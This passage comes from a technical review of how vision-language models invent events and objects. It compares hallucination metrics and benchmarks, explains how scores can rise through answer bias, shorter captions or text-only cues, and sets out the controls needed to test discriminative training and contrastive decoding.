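The model can increase this sum only by getting better at telling the pictures apart, so a discriminative signal can in principle overcome a language prior, given suitable pairs. It can also overcome scene shortcuts, but only if both pictures have the same kind of setting. If every carrying picture has a staircase and every riding picture has a road, the model can learn to distinguish the settings rather than the actions. A false caption that mentions a kangaroo would not help, because the model can reject it without identifying what the woman is doing.

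Events that a model invents late in a long description are harder to prevent with discriminative training. Choosing between two short sentences gives the model no practice in the situation that Zheng and colleagues describe, where it has already mentioned everything it recognises and still has to continue. Comparing whole descriptions, preferably ones the model wrote itself, is closer to that situation, but it might just teach the model to stop sooner.

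No choice of wrong answers can make up for missing visual information. If the woman gets on the bicycle between two sampled frames, or the encoder discards the difference, V_c and V_r are the same set of visual tokens. The two terms are then equal and opposite, so their sum stays at zero whatever the language model learns. Only more frames, or training that changes the encoder, could help.

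## How invented events are counted

Researchers count invented events in several ways. Some ask the model about events they have chosen. Others let the model describe the picture in its own words and then check the description. An older method measures how closely the model's text resembles a reference text.

### Questions with fixed answers

In a yes/no test, the model gets a picture and a statement, such as "the woman is riding the bicycle", and has to say whether the statement is true. Accuracy is the share of answers it gets right. Many researchers also report precision P, recall R and a score called F1 that combines them:

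$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

TP is the number of true statements that the model accepts, FP the number of false ones it accepts, and FN the number of true ones it rejects. If half the statements are true, a model that accepts every statement has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, even though it rejects no invented events. In the yes/no test by Jiang and colleagues, InstructBLIP answered yes to 98 per cent of the questions about objects in COCO images and had an F1 of 66.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaVA 1.5 answered more questions correctly (62 per cent against 50) but had an F1 of 48.5.

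Scoring questions in pairs removes much of this answer bias. VideoHallucer, one of the tests used in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), has 976 pairs, each with a basic question and one about a hallucination. As with Lee and colleagues' paired questions, a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use two wordings in *MoHallBench*, asking whether a video shows an action and then whether it shows no one doing it.

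Multiple-choice tests ask the model to pick the true event from a list, which can be much easier than answering yes/no questions. One part of *MoHallBench* uses actions with related purposes, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the Heimlich manoeuvre. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right action from four options 81.0 per cent of the time, but answered both wordings of the yes/no question correctly only 39.3 per cent of the time. Multiple choice only requires a model to rank the true action above the others, so it may still answer yes when asked about a false action separately.

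Neither format can detect an event that its questions don't cover. If a model tends to invent a kangaroo next to the zebras, a test with questions only about lions will miss it.

### Claims in free descriptions

In a free-description test, the model writes about the picture, and a person or another model checks its claims. Let D be the set of claims in the description and G the set of claims in a reference list of what the picture shows. The hallucination rate H and the coverage C are

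$$H = 1 - \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D|}, \qquad C = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Researchers call the hallucination rate CHAIR when the claims are mentions of objects, and *Hallu-PI* (2024) reports it together with coverage. The rate means little on its own. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that a model could get a perfect CHAIR score by naming one object correctly in the entire test and otherwise writing "a natural scene".

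*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) combines the two measures in HalFscore, which is an F1 with 1 − H as the precision and C as the recall:

$$\text{HalFscore} = \frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

GPT-4o turns the model's description and a detailed human caption into two graphs, with entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It then matches the graphs to find what the model invented and what it left out.

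Suppose a photograph shows a woman carrying a bicycle, a man holding a door and a dog following the woman. A model writes, "A woman rides a bicycle while a man holds a door." If we count only events, the description has two, one of them correct, and the reference has three, so H is 1/2, C is 1/3 and the F1 is 0.40. If the model had written only "a man holds a door", H would be 0, C would still be 1/3 and the F1 would be 0.50.

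HalFscore also counts entities, so the first description scores much better even though it still contains the false ride. The woman, the bicycle, the man and the door are all correct, so five of its six concepts match and H falls to 1/6. The reference contains eight concepts, so C is 5/8 and the F1 rises to 0.71.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, score objects and actions separately, which avoids this dilution. Their paper presents a training method called SANTA and a weighted HalFscore to evaluate it. If D and G are now the sets of action words in the description and the reference, the weighted version uses

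$$H_w = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \max_{g \in G} \cos(t,g), \qquad C_w = \frac{\sum_{t \in D \cap G} w(t)}{\sum_{g \in G} w(g)}$$

Here cos(t, g) is the similarity between the vectors of words t and g, and it equals 1 when the words are identical. The weight w(t) is higher for words that are distinctive of a text. The F1 combines 1 − H_w and C_w as before.

Chang and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising synonyms, but "ride" and "carry" are also related. If their similarity were 0.6, the false "ride" would get 60 per cent of the credit for a true event. The example's hallucination rate would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 and, with equal weights, its F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.47. The sets also don't record who did what, so a description that has the dog holding the door would get the same action score.

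The choice of formula has a large effect on results. For the same captions of a video's overall content, LLaVA-Video's action hallucination rate was 76.5 per cent with exact word matching and 58.4 per cent with the weighted version. Even the lower figure probably overstates how many actions the model invented, because it also counts actions that are visible in the video but missing from the reference. Chang and colleagues describe the original HalFscore as exact matching, whereas *PerturboLLaVA* used GPT-4o to match concepts, so scores with the same name in the two papers are not comparable.

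People can check claims against the video itself, without a reference. In *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), five annotators checked each sentence of the detailed captions that five models wrote for 500 videos. Which model looked more reliable depended on whether one counted captions or sentences. InternVL3.5 had the smallest share of captions with any false sentence, at 85.6 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. However, its captions were shorter, at about 11 sentences compared with 19, and on average 39.5 per cent of the sentences in them were false, compared with 24.1 per cent for Gemini.

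### Similarity to a reference answer

BLEU-4 compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the model's text with those in a reference. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the model's runs that also occur in the reference, the score is

$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where b is 1 unless the model's text is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose the reference is "a woman carries a bicycle up the stairs" and a model falsely answers "a woman rides a bicycle up the stairs". The shares of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in the reference are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, which gives a BLEU score of 0.59. The correct answer "someone is lugging her bike upstairs" has no words in common with the reference and scores 0. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, also scores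 the false answer higher. BERTScore compares word vectors from a language model, so it would score the correct paraphrase higher than BLEU and ROUGE-L do. But it would probably score the false answer highly too, because only one word differs and that word is related to the right one.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well several automatic scores correlate with human judgment. They had LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP describe 50 COCO images, and 15 annotators judged the hallucinations. On a scale where 100 is perfect correlation, BLEU-4 scored −1.3, ROUGE-L −6.7, CHAIR 17.8, GPT-4V as a judge 42.2, and the researchers' own detector 47.3.

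If each model described each image once, there were 150 descriptions. With that many, the measured correlation could easily fall anywhere from −16 to 16 even if the true correlation were zero, so the two negative values indicate no relationship rather than an inverse one. The two model judges are too close to rank, but both are clearly better than the similarity scores.

If training raises a model's BLEU or ROUGE score on event reasoning, its answers have become more like the references, but they may contain just as many invented events as before. BERTScore, which Jiang and colleagues did not test, also measures how closely an answer resembles a reference, not whether the picture supports the answer. All three scores can penalise a reasonable inference that the reference doesn't include.

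### Events in both kinds of test

Jiang and colleagues used the same four types of error in a yes/no test and in free descriptions. For the yes/no test, they took 5,000 COCO images and 5,000 web images and had GPT-4 insert an error of each type into the true captions. They then asked six models whether each caption accurately reflected the image. They measured errors in free descriptions with their own detector, a fine-tuned version of LLaVA 1.5.

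The table gives averages over the six models and both sets of images. The second and fourth columns are recalculations from the published results.

| Type of error | Yes/no F1, published | Yes/no F1, corrected | Share of faulty long descriptions | Share of all long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 52.8 | 52.8 | 38.3% | 22% |
| Relation | 52.6 | 52.6 | 12.7% | 6% |
| Attribute | 51.8 | 51.8 | 8.8% | 4% |
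| Event | 54.3 | 52.6 | 41.2% | 24% |

In the published figures, events are the easiest type of hallucination for models in the yes/no test but the most frequent type in long descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an invented event contains many details that conflict with the picture, so a model can easily reject it when someone else presents it. They conclude that free descriptions are the better test for events, while yes/no questions are good enough for the other types.

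Events seem to lead in the yes/no test because of an error in the results for LLaVA 1.5. Recall depends only on the true captions, which are the same for all four types, so it should be the same for all four. For COCO images, the model's recall is 35.6 per cent for objects, attributes and relations but 45.6 per cent for events. Its precision and share of yes answers imply that recall for events is also about 35.6 per cent. For web images, recall for events is given as 41.9 per cent, but the other figures imply 21.9. Correcting both lowers the average for events to 52.6, level with relations and just below objects.

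The lead of invented events over object errors is also small in free descriptions. The 41.2 per cent is a share of only the descriptions that contained some hallucination. Invented events account for about 24 per cent of all long descriptions, and object errors for about 22 per cent. For COCO images alone, object errors were slightly more common.

A weaker version of the result does hold. All four types of error were about equally hard for the models to reject, yet object and event errors appeared in long descriptions roughly three to five times as often as relation and attribute errors. A yes/no score for one type of error is therefore a poor guide to how often models will make that error themselves.

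Newer evidence also suggests that models find it hard to reject invented events. Kim and colleagues asked models to find the false sentences in the captions they had collected, which contained real model errors. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but even with the soundtrack it found only 39.9 per cent of the false sentences in an average caption. Qwen3-VL-32B found 19.6 per cent. Gemini's F1 score was above 40 on other models' captions but fell by nearly half on its own captions, which is a problem for training methods that rely on a model checking itself. The false sentences included wrong objects and locations as well as wrong actions, and some of the videos were very long, so the scores don't measure only how well models reject invented events.

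Errors inserted on purpose may be easier to spot. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 classify the errors in false answers that people had deliberately written for their dataset, and in ordinary outputs from five models, including Gemma 3 itself. It was right 66.4 per cent of the time on the human-written answers and 45.9 to 57.4 per cent on the model outputs. The mix of error types differed between the two sets, which may account for some of the gap.

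### Questions and descriptions compared

Kaul and colleagues' results cast doubt on the claim that yes/no questions are good enough for objects. They had 11 models describe 5,000 COCO images in detail. COCO's labels for 80 object categories are nearly exhaustive, so the researchers could tell which objects were absent. Three versions of the language model FLAN-T5 then read each description, without the image, and answered three wordings of a question about whether it implied that a given object was present. The researchers kept a verdict only if all nine answers agreed. Their main score, averaged over the categories, is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall:

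$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Kaul and colleagues compared this score with POPE, a test made up of direct yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.2, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically. POPE covers a small sample of images and objects, but when they extended it to every image and category, the correlation was still only 0.4.

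The tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. LLaVA 1.5 scored higher than LLaVA 1.3 on POPE (86.1 against 73.0) but lower on the description test (66.8 against 76.5). The newer version answered questions about objects better but invented more objects when it wrote freely, and the precision of its descriptions was 69.9 per cent, down from 79.9.

Kaul and colleagues write in their abstract that hallucinations in yes/no answers and in descriptions are "often anti-correlated", but their overall results don't support a claim that strong. The correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 are weakly positive, and with 11 models neither is clearly different from zero. Progress on yes/no questions doesn't guarantee progress in descriptions, but it doesn't generally make them worse either.

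Their method would be hard to apply to events, because no dataset lists everything that is and isn't happening in a picture. Chen and colleagues' test allows a narrower comparison for actions. They cut videos just before an expected outcome, such as a diver entering the water. They asked ten models whether the outcome appeared in the video and, separately, had them describe the actions. They used DeepSeek, with manual review, to check whether the descriptions included the missing outcome.

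If the two tasks measured the same tendency, the models that were best at rejecting the missing outcome would mention it least, and the rank correlation would be close to −1. Calculated from the published results, it is 0.10 for accuracy on the cut videos and −0.48 for the stricter score that requires correct answers to both wordings. The second figure is in the expected direction but could easily be chance with only ten models. LLaVA-Video correctly rejected the missing outcome 7.2 per cent of the time and mentioned it in 36.0 per cent of its descriptions, while Qwen2-VL rejected it 42.3 per cent of the time but mentioned it in 66.8 per cent. The mention rate ignores coverage, so a model that seldom describes how an action ends would do well.

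Chang and colleagues found a similar divergence when they applied plain fine-tuning to LLaVA-Video. The action hallucination rate in its overall captions fell from 76.5 to 67.6 per cent, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about actions fell from 83.1 to 65.6 per cent. Coverage of actions also fell, from 33.0 to 23.3 per cent, so the captions had fewer unmatched actions but also left more actions out. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that THRONE's main finding extends to actions. Neither study covers inferred causes or intentions.

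### Scores of recent models

Huang and colleagues' survey lists 19 tests of video hallucination. Fourteen include yes/no questions, and only three ask for captions. The best reported scores vary widely between tests. GPT-4o reached 91.9 per cent on EventHallusion, Zhang and colleagues' test of common and unusual events. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.8 per cent on NOAH's composite videos and 53.1 per cent on ELV-Halluc, which tests whether models attribute something to the wrong part of a long video.

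A single overall score can hide which ability improved. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* combines results on EventHallusion's 409 yes/no questions and 302 descriptions into one score, weighted by the number of each. A method that raised yes/no accuracy by 20 points and left the descriptions unchanged would raise the overall score by 11.5 points. The model that judges the descriptions has also changed, from GPT-4o in the original study to a GPT-5.6 model, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

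On Chen and colleagues' cut videos, the ten open models answered both wordings correctly in only 5.5 to 29.1 per cent of cases. The missing outcome appeared in 5.7 per cent of Tarsier2's descriptions and in 36.0 to 66.8 per cent of those from the other nine models. The researchers also cut diving videos at different points and asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether the diver entered the water. The model was right 80.4 per cent of the time when the video stopped a tenth of the way through the dive, 13.5 per cent of the time when it stopped at four tenths, and almost never when it stopped at seven tenths.

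Kim and colleagues' captions are the best evidence of how often recent models make false statements when they write freely. The average share of false sentences was 24.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 26.5 for Qwen3-VL-32B and between 39 and 45 for the other three. Wrong actions, order and counts made up a substantial part of the errors. All five models are weaker than the best available by late 2026, which may well make fewer errors.

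Tests built from model outputs become dated as models change, so Mickus and colleagues collected human-written errors. People wrote 400 false answers in Chinese, English, French or Italian, and after translation and correction the set had 1,600. To see whether it could replace model outputs, the researchers had ten models detect errors in both and compared their scores across the four languages. Scores on the human-written answers correlated with scores on a given model's outputs at between 0.71 and 0.92. The detectors therefore rank in much the same order on the human-written set, even though its errors seem easier to classify. The set has no separate label for events, which fall under "invention" or "mischaracterization" along with objects and properties, so it can't yet be used to score invented events alone.

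## How a score can rise without fewer invented events

A training method can improve nearly all of these scores without making a model invent fewer events. The model may have started answering yes more often or writing less. It may also have learned to recognise wrong answers by their wording, which it can do without the picture.

### Saying yes more often

Suppose a model ignores the picture and says yes to a random share s of the questions in a balanced yes/no test. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is s, so

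$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times s}{0.5 + s} = \frac{s}{s + 0.5}$$

As s rises from 0.25 to 1, F1 doubles from 33.3 to 66.7, while accuracy stays at 50 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues also asked about events in COCO images, and the results show the same pattern as their object questions. InstructBLIP had an F1 of 66.2, higher than LLaVA 1.5's 58.9 (48.9 with the corrected recall), but it answered fewer questions correctly (49.6 per cent against 62.7). InstructBLIP accepted almost every invented event. Its published yes rate is 84.3 per cent, but its precision and recall imply a rate above 99 per cent. LLaVA 1.5 rejected about 90 per cent of the invented events, but its F1 is lower because it also rejected about 64 per cent of the true captions.

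Jiang and colleagues use F1 again to test a training method. They turned 130,000 images, with true captions and captions containing deliberate errors, into training questions and added these to LLaVA 1.5's usual fine-tuning data. The resulting model, Hal-VL, had an average F1 of 69.7 on COCO images and 71.9 on web images, up from 47.6 and 34.0. But always answering yes would have scored 66.7. Since the comparison gives only F1, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from a change in how often the model answers yes.

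Accuracy is harder to inflate, but a moderate shift towards accepting more statements can still raise it. Suppose a model accepts 70 per cent of true statements and 5 per cent of false ones, for an accuracy of 82.5 per cent. If it then accepts 80 per cent of true statements and 10 per cent of false ones, its accuracy rises to 85 per cent, even though it accepts twice as many invented events.

### Writing less, or less specifically

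Longer descriptions are more likely to contain an error, so a model can lower its share of faulty descriptions just by writing less. Style can also change this share, even at a fixed length. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) generated equally long continuations of captions from either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive detail but no extra objects. The share of continuations containing an invented object was 20.0 per cent after the neutral opening and 31.7 per cent after the descriptive one. Yet the share of object mentions that were invented barely changed, from 23.7 to 24.1 per cent. A method that made captions plainer could reverse this effect and appear to cut hallucinations by more than a third.

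An example in *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) shows how hard it can be to judge such improvements. The paper presents two captions for a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress. The ordinary caption has 103 words and invents two more dogs and two people. The caption from the paper's method has none of these errors and adds a comparison with the Mona Lisa. But it has only 46 words, and it uses 14 of them to say that the composition and the dog's attire "create a unique and interesting visual experience".

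Jiang and colleagues compared Hal-VL's descriptions with LLaVA 1.5's at a matched length of about ten tokens. On COCO images, 70.9 per cent of Hal-VL's descriptions were free of hallucinations, against a published 47.4 per cent for LLaVA 1.5. The 47.4 figure seems to be a copying error, because elsewhere in the paper it is the original LLaVA's result and LLaVA 1.5 scores 55.7. If so, the gain is about 15 points rather than 24. The gain may well be real, but the comparison does not measure coverage, and "some animals are standing in a field" is as long as "two zebras graze beside a dirt road" and much less likely to be wrong.

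### Recognising wrong answers by their wording

Researchers usually produce wrong captions by rule or with a language model, and these often read differently from captions that people wrote about real pictures. In one older test, models must reject "The grass is eating the horse", which anyone can do without looking at the picture.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the extent of this problem by testing two text-only models, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar. Each model chose the caption it scored higher, without seeing the picture. The paper compared them with 17 versions of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a picture and a sentence match. On nine of ten existing tasks, a text-only model beat the best version of CLIP.

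The researchers then built a new test, SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed any that happened to be true. Finally, the researchers dropped examples until the two text-only models no longer favoured the true captions and both scored about 50 per cent, the level of chance.

They could then check what training on hard negatives had actually achieved. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO captions, with and without wrong captions of a given type, and tested each resulting model on both the old and new kinds of wrong caption. In the table, each hard-negative model was trained on the type of wrong caption in its row.

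| Type of wrong caption | Old kind, plain fine-tuning | Old kind, with hard negatives | SugarCrepe, plain fine-tuning | SugarCrepe, with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word or phrase replaced | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Two words or phrases swapped | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Negation (old) or addition (SugarCrepe) | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

Training with hard negatives raised scores by 17 to 38 points on the old kind of caption, but by only 0.3 to 5.4 points on SugarCrepe. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from learning how the wrong captions were worded, though models still improved slightly on captions with replaced or swapped words.

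This shortcut is a particular problem for invented events because a model that learns to reject implausible sentences relies more heavily on its language prior, which favours "riding" even when a woman is carrying her bicycle. Training on captions like the one about the grass could raise a test score while making the model worse at reporting unusual events.

Models can often pick the true caption in SugarCrepe without seeing the picture, even though the test was filtered to make this harder. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model on web data and tested it on the captions alone. It picked the true caption 79.0 per cent of the time, and 82.4 per cent after fine-tuning on COCO, while a standard version of CLIP scored 72.9 per cent with the pictures. Models closely related to the grammar model used to filter the test still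 scored about 68 per cent. Removing the cues that one or two models use evidently leaves others in place.

Udandarao and colleagues also examined VALSE, a test with separate scores for actions. When the wrong caption swapped the participants in an action, the language model LLaMA 2 chose the right caption 88.6 per cent of the time without the picture, compared with 68.6 per cent for CLIP. When the wrong caption named a different action, CLIP scored 75.6 per cent and LLaMA 2 scored 69.6 per cent. Replacing the action is the better design for testing events, but a model can still get far more than half the answers right without the picture.

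### Rejecting true statements too

A model can also learn that any altered caption is false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this with what they call hard positives, which are small changes that keep a caption true. "Grasping" for "holding" is one example. If c is the original caption, c₋ the false one and c₊ the altered but true one, a model that gives caption c the matching score s(c) passes their stricter test only if

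$$s(c) > s(c_-) \quad \text{and} \quad s(c_+) > s(c_-)$$

A model counts as brittle on an example if it ranks one of the two true captions above the false one and the other below it. The table gives results for captions with one word or phrase replaced. SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP that other researchers had already fine-tuned with hard negatives.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Both true captions beat it | Brittle |
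|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives and positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DAC-LLM beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only 2 points on the stricter one. The models' average matching scores show why. CLIP gave the original caption 0.234, the true paraphrase 0.229 and the false caption 0.226. DAC-LLM gave them 0.160, 0.131 and 0.134, so on average it rated the true paraphrase slightly below the false caption.

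Kamath and colleagues explain that in ordinary hard-negative training every altered caption is wrong. The model can therefore lower its loss by detecting that a caption was altered, without learning which alterations change the meaning. In the bicycle example, a model trained to reject "riding" in favour of "carrying" might reject "lugging" as well.

Across seven earlier models and two types of alteration, brittleness rose in ten of fourteen cases, not the "almost all" that they report. The stricter score still improved in eleven, so hard-negative training usually helped somewhat, but much less than the usual test suggested. Adding hard positives improved the stricter score further but lowered the usual one, so a researcher who looked only at the usual test would have rejected the better model.

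### Extra data and familiar questions

Fine-tuning with wrong answers also gives a model more pictures, more correct captions and more practice with a certain kind of question, all of which can raise its score. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, plain fine-tuning on COCO raised CLIP's SugarCrepe score for swapped captions from 63.3 to 70.8 per cent, and hard negatives raised it to 76.2. The hard negatives added 5.4 points, but comparing the final model only with the original would attribute the full 12.9-point gain to them.

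Two of Hal-VL's evaluations are connected to its training data. The same GPT-4 procedure produced the wrong captions in the training data and in the yes/no test, so the model may have learned to recognise that procedure's style. The detector that judged its descriptions was also trained on a collection derived from the same data. But Hal-VL also did better than LLaVA 1.5 on an outside test, MMHal-Bench, so familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

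Answer format alone can have a large effect on a score. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video on captions, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about actions fell by more than 17 points. The model may just have become worse at choosing from a list. If so, training it to choose from lists could produce a similar rise in accuracy without improving how well it recognizes actions.

### The case of contrastive decoding

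Contrastive decoding changes how a finished model generates text and involves no training, but researchers have examined its gains more thoroughly than those of most training methods. The model processes the question twice, once with the picture V and once with a distorted version V′. It then scores each possible next token w as

$$\ell_{CD}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(w \mid V) - \alpha\,\ell(w \mid V')$$

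where ℓ is the model's score before conversion into a probability and α sets the strength of the contrast. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the original version for images, the distortion is random noise. The idea is that with the picture obscured, the model has little except its language prior to go on, so subtracting the second score should remove whatever the prior contributed.

In the ideal case this would work. If V′ contained no evidence at all, its score would be the log prior, and the result would be

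$$\ell_{CD} = \text{log prior} + (1+\alpha) \times \text{log evidence}$$

The prior stays the same, but the evidence counts more. In the bicycle example, the prior favours riding by 9 to 1 and the evidence favours carrying by 5 to 1. Setting α to 1 changes the odds of riding from 9/5 to 9/25, so its probability falls from 64 to 26 per cent.

The subtraction can also make absurd tokens probable, so these methods add a plausibility constraint. A token remains available only if its original probability is at least β times that of the most probable token, where β is usually 0.1.

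The reported gains were modest but consistent. In results from Chen, Liu and Qiu, VCD raised LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on POPE, the yes/no test about objects, by 2.0 to 2.9 points, and their own version raised it by 4.5 to 4.9. As late as August 2026, the survey *Beyond Tokens* described the approach as effective against object hallucination.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute VCD's higher score on POPE to a shift towards answering yes. On POPE's COCO questions with randomly chosen absent objects, half the answers should be yes, but LLaVA 1.5 said yes only 39.2 per cent of the time. With the distorted picture, it said yes only 28.2 per cent of the time. VCD subtracts this stronger tendency to say no, which raised the model's yes rate to 46.4 per cent and its accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On a harder set of questions about images from another collection,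 GQA, the model already said yes too often. There VCD raised the yes rate from 54.0 to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

Yin and colleagues then tried two sham methods that cannot improve a model's perception of images. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to yes whenever yes and no were about equally probable. On the same COCO questions, the sham methods scored 87.6 and 89.6 per cent, compared with 88.6 for VCD. With the larger LLaVA 1.5, both scored higher than VCD.

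The plausibility constraint accounts for another part of the gains. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 91.2 per cent to the correct answer, no, and 8.8 per cent to yes. If it uses sampling, which chooses at random according to these probabilities, it will be wrong 8.8 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12 per cent, so yes is excluded and the model always answers correctly. Sampling then gives the same answer as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In nine comparisons on GQA, the constraint alone added an average of 1.4 points to sampling, compared with 2.0 for VCD. That is about 70 per cent of the gain, less than the "nearly all" that the paper claims.

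*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether VCD's correction depends on the model being wrong. The researchers put 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA 1.5 and compared its false yes answers with its correct ones. VCD is meant to push the false answers towards no, but it pushed 96.5 per cent of them further towards yes. The size of the push separated false from correct answers with a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting for individual pictures also lowered accuracy, which rose from 85.0 to 86.5 per cent when the researchers applied VCD's average adjustment to every question instead.

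They also tested free-form descriptions of 500 COCO images. The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. SID is a variant that discards the most useful visual tokens instead of adding noise.

| Method | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
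| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Neither contrastive method did better than greedy decoding on any model, and on the two newer models the constraint worked better without the contrast. On LLaVA 1.5, replacing VCD's adjustments with random noise of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2 to 51.4 per cent. These figures don't include coverage, so greedy decoding might have scored better partly because it mentioned fewer objects.

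Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination. Their evidence is strong for VCD, but their criterion is too strict for SID, because they count any increase in the scores of hallucinated objects against a method. The choice between two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, and SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones in all three models.

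*CONCOR*, from November 2026, makes this difference its main measure. If g is a real object, h a hallucinated one and Δ the original score minus the distorted one, contrastive decoding helps when

$$\Delta_g - \Delta_h > 0$$

The test has 2,000 COCO images, each with five objects to choose from, and measures Δ without the plausibility constraint. VCD again failed, moving LLaVA 1.5 in the right direction on only 41.6 per cent of questions and lowering its accuracy from 71.1 to 69.2 per cent. SID raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, correcting 288 wrong answers but making 81 correct ones wrong. AvisC, which alters visual tokens according to the attention they receive, raised it to 83.1 per cent, correcting 255 answers and making 15 wrong.

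This is a partial defence of the newer variants, but the accuracy figures come from sampling, where a method can score higher just by making the model's most probable answer more probable, as greedy decoding would. The test also involves picking one object from a list, which is very different from writing a description.

Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, describe a further weakness that appears in long descriptions. As a model writes, its next token depends less on the picture and more on its own earlier text. The scores with and without the picture then become similar, so subtracting one from the other changes little at the point where invented objects are most common. They therefore also remove important words from the input without the picture, and report a 20 per cent improvement in object hallucination scores. Neither re-examination tested this method.

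All of this work concerns objects. Zhang and colleagues tried a contrastive method on video events, and it raised yes/no accuracy by two to three points. The sham methods could add about as much on objects, so the contrastive method needs the same checks.

### Controls for a convincing ablation

The most important comparison is with plain fine-tuning on the same pictures and correct answers, for the same number of training steps. Only the wrong answers should differ. If the discriminative version trains on multiple-choice questions, the plain version needs to as well, perhaps with wrong options drawn at random from other pictures.

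Researchers should then repeat training and testing with the pictures removed or swapped for unrelated ones. If the score rises just as much when the model trains on unrelated pictures, the improvement came from the text. This check also matters for preference optimization, because a model can learn which of two answers to favour without using the picture.

Running a text-only model on a test shows how much of the test can be answered from the wording alone. The text-only model should be trained on the same kind of wrong answers as the model being tested, since an untrained one may miss cues that the tested model has learned. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source and having models match several captions to several pictures at once. If "a woman carries a bicycle" is right for one picture and wrong for the next, choosing the more plausible sentence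 doesn't raise a text-only model's score. The test should also include true paraphrases, and the results should list the yes rate and the separate acceptance rates for true and false statements.

Kaul and colleagues found that yes/no or multiple-choice tests can rank models in the opposite order from tests that count errors in free descriptions, so the first kind of test cannot replace the second. Tests of free descriptions should report both error rate and coverage, and should compare models at matched description length with the same decoding method. The baselines should include greedy decoding.

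People should check a sample of the descriptions against the pictures without knowing which model wrote each one, especially if an automatic judge was trained on the same data as the model.

Finally, confirming a small gain requires repeated training runs with different random seeds, and enough test items. With 500 descriptions and an error rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error on a single figure is about 4.4 points either way. The 1.8-point difference between SID and greedy decoding on LLaVA 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

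## Training a model to pick the right event from several

Tao and colleagues made the most direct claim that discriminative training reduces invented events in event reasoning. They argued that a model trained only on correct sequences of events can hallucinate when it has to supply a cause or consequence itself. Their method, MEEL (Multi-Modal Event Evolution Learning), adds multiple-choice questions to the training data, in which the model must pick the correct event from three. With these questions, the model's written answers came closer to the reference answers on all five tests in the ablation, and Tao and colleagues concluded that the questions had mitigated hallucination. Whether the results support that conclusion depends partly on where the events came from and what the model learned to reject from the incorrect ones.

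### Seed events and their graphs

Each training example starts from a seed event, a picture paired with a sentence about what is happening in it. A few verbs dominate collections of such pairs, so Tao and colleagues used a parser to find the main verb of each sentence and limited the number of events they kept per verb.

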